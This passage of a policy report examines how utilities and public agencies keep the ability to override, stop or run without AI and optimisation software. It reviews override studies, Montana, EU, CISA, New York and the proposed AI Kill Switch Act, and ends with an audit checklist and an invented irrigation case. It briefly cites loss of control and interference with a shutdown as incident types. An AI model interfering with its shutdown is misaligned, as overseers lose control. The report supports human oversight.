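The best-known evidence comes from companies where a program forecasts demand for products and a planner may then change the forecast. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward changes were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were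 more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

The difference in size probably matters because planners make large changes when they have information the program lacks, such as a coming promotion, and small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. If so, the remedy is to discourage small changes while keeping the power to make large ones. A water company could ask its operators not to make changes that would move less than 5% of the day's pumping, unless safety is involved. It should also check whether their changes consistently lean in one direction. Planners in that study tended to be optimistic, but pump operators are more likely to be cautious and keep the tanks too full.

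The study is a limited guide to allocation systems because it covers forecasts rather than decisions about who gets what, and today's software may leave less room for improvement than the programs of the 2000s did. Average accuracy also gives little weight to rare disasters. If operators make 100 needless changes that waste $60 each, they lose $6,000, but a single change that prevents a $50,000 burst main saves more than eight times that amount.

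One study suggests that people can recognise when software is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline whose workers decided which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A statistical tool showed them a risk score for each report, and for a time a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

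That is encouraging, although it doesn't mean they caught most of the errors. The workers could also use their own information, from the call and the family's records. An operator who sees only what the software displays has nothing to compare it with, and would probably do worse. Independent readings, such as a laboratory test or a gauge on the tank, therefore improve people's overrides too.

The result also suggests that a small obstacle need not stop people from making good changes. An organisation can require a second signature for takeovers that are neither urgent nor related to safety. This would make it harder for a manager to favour a district, or for an intruder with one stolen password to do damage. Urgent takeovers should need only one person, who should have to explain the decision afterwards.

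The company can then check whether its staff's changes help by comparing the actual cost after each change with a calculation of what the software's plan would have cost. Suppose that over six months the small changes lost $4,000 and the large ones saved $30,000. The company should then raise the size below which it discourages changes, and keep the power to make large ones. If the large changes also lose money, it should find out what the staff were trying to prevent before it restricts those changes.

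## What laws and official guidance require, and how to check compliance

Most organisations that rehearse taking back control do so by choice. However, EOP-008 requires North American grid operators to move to a backup control centre every year and time the move. Newer rules on AI in essential services rarely address whether people could run the service without the software. A Montana bill originally addressed this, but legislators deleted that part.

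### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) began as Senate Bill 212. It mainly limits how far state and local government may restrict the private use of computers, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls "in whole or in part". The legislature printed an amended version that contains both that section's deleted wording and its replacement.

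| Subject | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Return to human control | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time" | No duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | The operator must consider what a full shutdown could disrupt | No duty |
| Service without the AI | The operator must have a fallback and a plan to keep running | No duty |
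| Testing | The operator must review its risk management policy every year and test it | No duty |
| Risk management policy | Must include the fallback and the plan | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework |

The act kept only the requirement for a policy, which the operator may write after the AI is already in control. It sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to do so. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. One of the frameworks the act suggests, from the US standards institute NIST, recommends having a way to disengage an AI system, but the operator only has to consider that advice.

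The act also covers few allocation systems. It applies to machine learning that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. It would not cover an optimiser like the one that dispatches British batteries, and it might not cover a machine-learning pump scheduler.

Another deletion from the draft could matter more in the long run. Under the act, a government restriction on computing must serve a compelling public interest. The draft listed the ability to return a facility to human control as one such interest, but the enacted law lists only the writing of a policy. Because the list is not exhaustive, a Montana city could still require its water supplier to be able to return its facilities to human control, but the city would have to argue that this is a compelling interest.

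The deleted wording had a weakness, since a "reasonable" time could mean seconds for grid frequency and weeks for a benefits agency. Legislators could have fixed this by requiring people to be in control before the available time runs out.

Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have proposed right-to-compute measures. Anyone assessing one should check whether it includes a duty to return to human control, because a state that copied Montana's enacted text would require only the policy.

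### The EU's human oversight duty

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. The supplier must design such a system so that people can disregard, override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

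This covers the stop and the override, but not the work that follows. The act mentions backup plans only as one way to make a system robust. Suppliers must test their systems before selling them, but organisations that use these systems do not have to rehearse running the service without them.

The term "safety component" also narrows the duty. The act's introductory text describes safety components as parts that protect people or infrastructure but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity may therefore fall outside the duty, even if staff no longer know how to schedule the pumps without it. Tools that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits fall in a separate high-risk category, but a tool that only follows rules written by people is not AI under the act.

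These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The later date is the one to plan for, but an operator should confirm it in the act's current consolidated text.

### The 2025 guidance on industrial AI

The most practical official advice is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. Nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA, published it in December 2025. It mainly addresses machine learning and language models, but the agencies say it can also apply to older statistical and rule-based automation, so it could cover almost every system an operator might have to take over.

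The agencies tell operators to make sure any process using AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features under agreed conditions, and the operator should ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. The agencies also warn that staff may lose manual skills, and suggest training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.

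The advice on testing is weaker. It covers how to test the AI, first on separate equipment and then in production, but not how to test the people who would replace it, so a company could follow that chapter closely without learning how long those people would need to take over.

### New York's order on utilities

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). According to Utility Dive, utilities must list all their AI uses and disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. They must also report twice a year and state what kind of model each system uses, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports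 were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

Neither account mentions a duty to provide a stop, an override or a fallback. The order is still a useful start, since the commission said it was unclear how much the state's utilities used AI, and nobody can audit a system they don't know about. The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which could include an optimiser with no machine learning. But if the form offers only "machine learning" and "generative AI" as model types, a utility might leave its optimiser out.

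The commission could learn much more by also asking in the inventory when staff last did each job without the system and how long they took to get it under control.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Most of the allocation systems described so far are much too small to be covered, but a utility could depend on a covered model through a supplier's product.

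Those companies would have to be able to stop their models, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Under the bill, these incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The department would then have to verify that the company had obeyed. The bill does not require a routine test beforehand.

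The bill mentions moving "an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system", or to an earlier version, only as something the department must consider when it writes the detailed rules. The department must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The final rules could leave out backups. Even if they included them, the duty would fall on the AI company, which can keep an earlier version of its model available but has no way to ensure that a water company's operators stay practiced at running the system without AI.

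A customer might get very little warning, because the AI company would have to notify users of an order only "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time. An unsuccessful request could take a week, so a utility that relies on a covered model should be able to manage without it for at least that long. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about continuity for businesses.

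This risk exists even if the bill fails. The bill's sponsors say the Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Utilities are also starting to build on large models. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, told Utility Dive in September that it would use AI agents on a Google platform to carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones.

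In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Stop | Override | Service without the AI | Test of a takeover |
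|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana act | Operators of critical infrastructure that use certain AI | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Yes | Yes | Backup plans optional | No |
| 2025 guidance | Nobody; it is voluntary | Advised | Advised | Advised | Not described |
| New York order | Gas, water and electric utilities | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
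| AI Kill Switch Act (not law) | The largest AI providers | Yes | No | The department must consider it | No; only a check after an emergency order |

### Paperwork and the advantage of large firms

Critics can argue that such rules produce little besides documents. An operator can comply with Montana's act, for example, by having a policy that nobody has ever tested. Even an accurate inventory is hard to produce. New York law already requires an annual list of the AI systems that state agencies use (New York State Senate, *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*). But Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) describes gaps in the reporting and cites a 2025 audit in which the state comptroller blamed inadequate guidance and "non-existent training". If the state struggles to list its own systems, it will probably also find it hard to check the lists that utilities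 submit.

The other complaint is that compliance costs favour large firms. Suppose a policy costs $30,000 a year to write and update, whatever the size of the utility. That is $30 per household in a town of 1,000 households and 10 cents per household in a city of 300,000 households. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts smaller AI companies for this reason, and the department would have to consider the burden on small businesses whenever it updated the definitions. An exemption for small utilities would be harder to defend, because people in a small town need safe water as much as anyone else.

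Both complaints are mainly about rules that require documents. A regulator could instead require each utility to run a delegated function without its software for four hours a year, on a day the regulator chooses, and report what happened. A small utility with a few simple pumps may find this easier than a large one. The test would cost some overtime, and a utility could not pass it by hiring a consultant to write a better policy.

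Federal law might also be less likely to block such a rule. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would as introduced stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A state could probably still require a working fallback, because that duty falls on the water company using the software rather than on the developer.

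### An audit checklist

Arizona's utility regulator is also examining AI. EE Power's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* argues that the main question in the inquiry is what a utility can show about how its systems behave. It also predicts that other states will copy whichever framework comes first, which is a good reason to ask for the right evidence from the start. An auditor could ask for the following.

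| Subject | Evidence to ask for | Answer that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | A log of the last time it ran the service through a busy period, and a demonstration now | "The supplier guarantees 99.9% uptime" |
| Time | Measured delay and takeover time on a night shift, and the available time on a day of heavy demand | An estimate, or a measured total that isn't shorter than the available time |
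| Staff | Recent test scores for everyone on the rota | Course certificates, or any shift without someone who has passed |
| Records | Five past decisions, chosen by the auditor and reconstructed by someone who was off duty | "We can ask the supplier for that" |
| Contract | The signed exit terms, and proof that staff have opened an export without the supplier's help | "Our account manager has assured us" |
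| Legal power | The law or written delegation that lets a named official replace a result, and a case where one did | "Staff can escalate their concerns" |

The last row matters most for public agencies, and Australia's aged care tool would fail it.

The auditor should choose the day, the shift and the sample, and treat an answer of "we don't know" as a failure. A high score in one row shouldn't make up for a failure in another, because a takeover usually needs all six. If an operator has a 90% chance of passing each row and the chances are independent, its chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

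### The checklist applied

In this invented case, an irrigation district shares canal water among 400 farms using a machine-learning program that sets the gates every 15 minutes. The district has an off switch and a 40-page risk management policy, and together they would probably satisfy a law like Montana's.

The auditor starts with the fallback, a fixed rotation in which each farm gets water on set days. Staff ran it for two days in July, the busiest month, and they demonstrate it again without trouble. A clerk who was on leave last month reconstructs five of that month's deliveries from the records. The contract lets the district export its data and keep using the software for a year if the supplier fails, and staff have opened an export on an ordinary laptop. The district's bylaws let the duty operator change any delivery, and the log includes several such changes. The district passes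 these four parts of the audit.

It fails because staff can't always take over in time. If the gates stop moving when farms finish taking water, up to 0.5 cubic metres a second backs up into a pond with room for 9,000 cubic metres. At that rate, the pond would overflow after 9,000 ÷ 0.5 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours. In a daytime drill, staff needed 30 minutes to notice the failure and another three hours to take over. At night, the operator on call lives two hours away, so a repeat of the drill at 2 a.m. takes five and a half hours.

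It also fails on staff. Three of the four operators have passed a test of setting the gates by hand. The fourth joined after the software arrived, has never taken the test, and works alone every fourth weekend.

Both faults can be fixed without new software. If the district leaves room for 11,000 cubic metres in the pond at night, it will have just over six hours. Until the fourth operator passes the test, they can work weekends with a colleague. The auditor should then return for another night drill, without telling the district which night.
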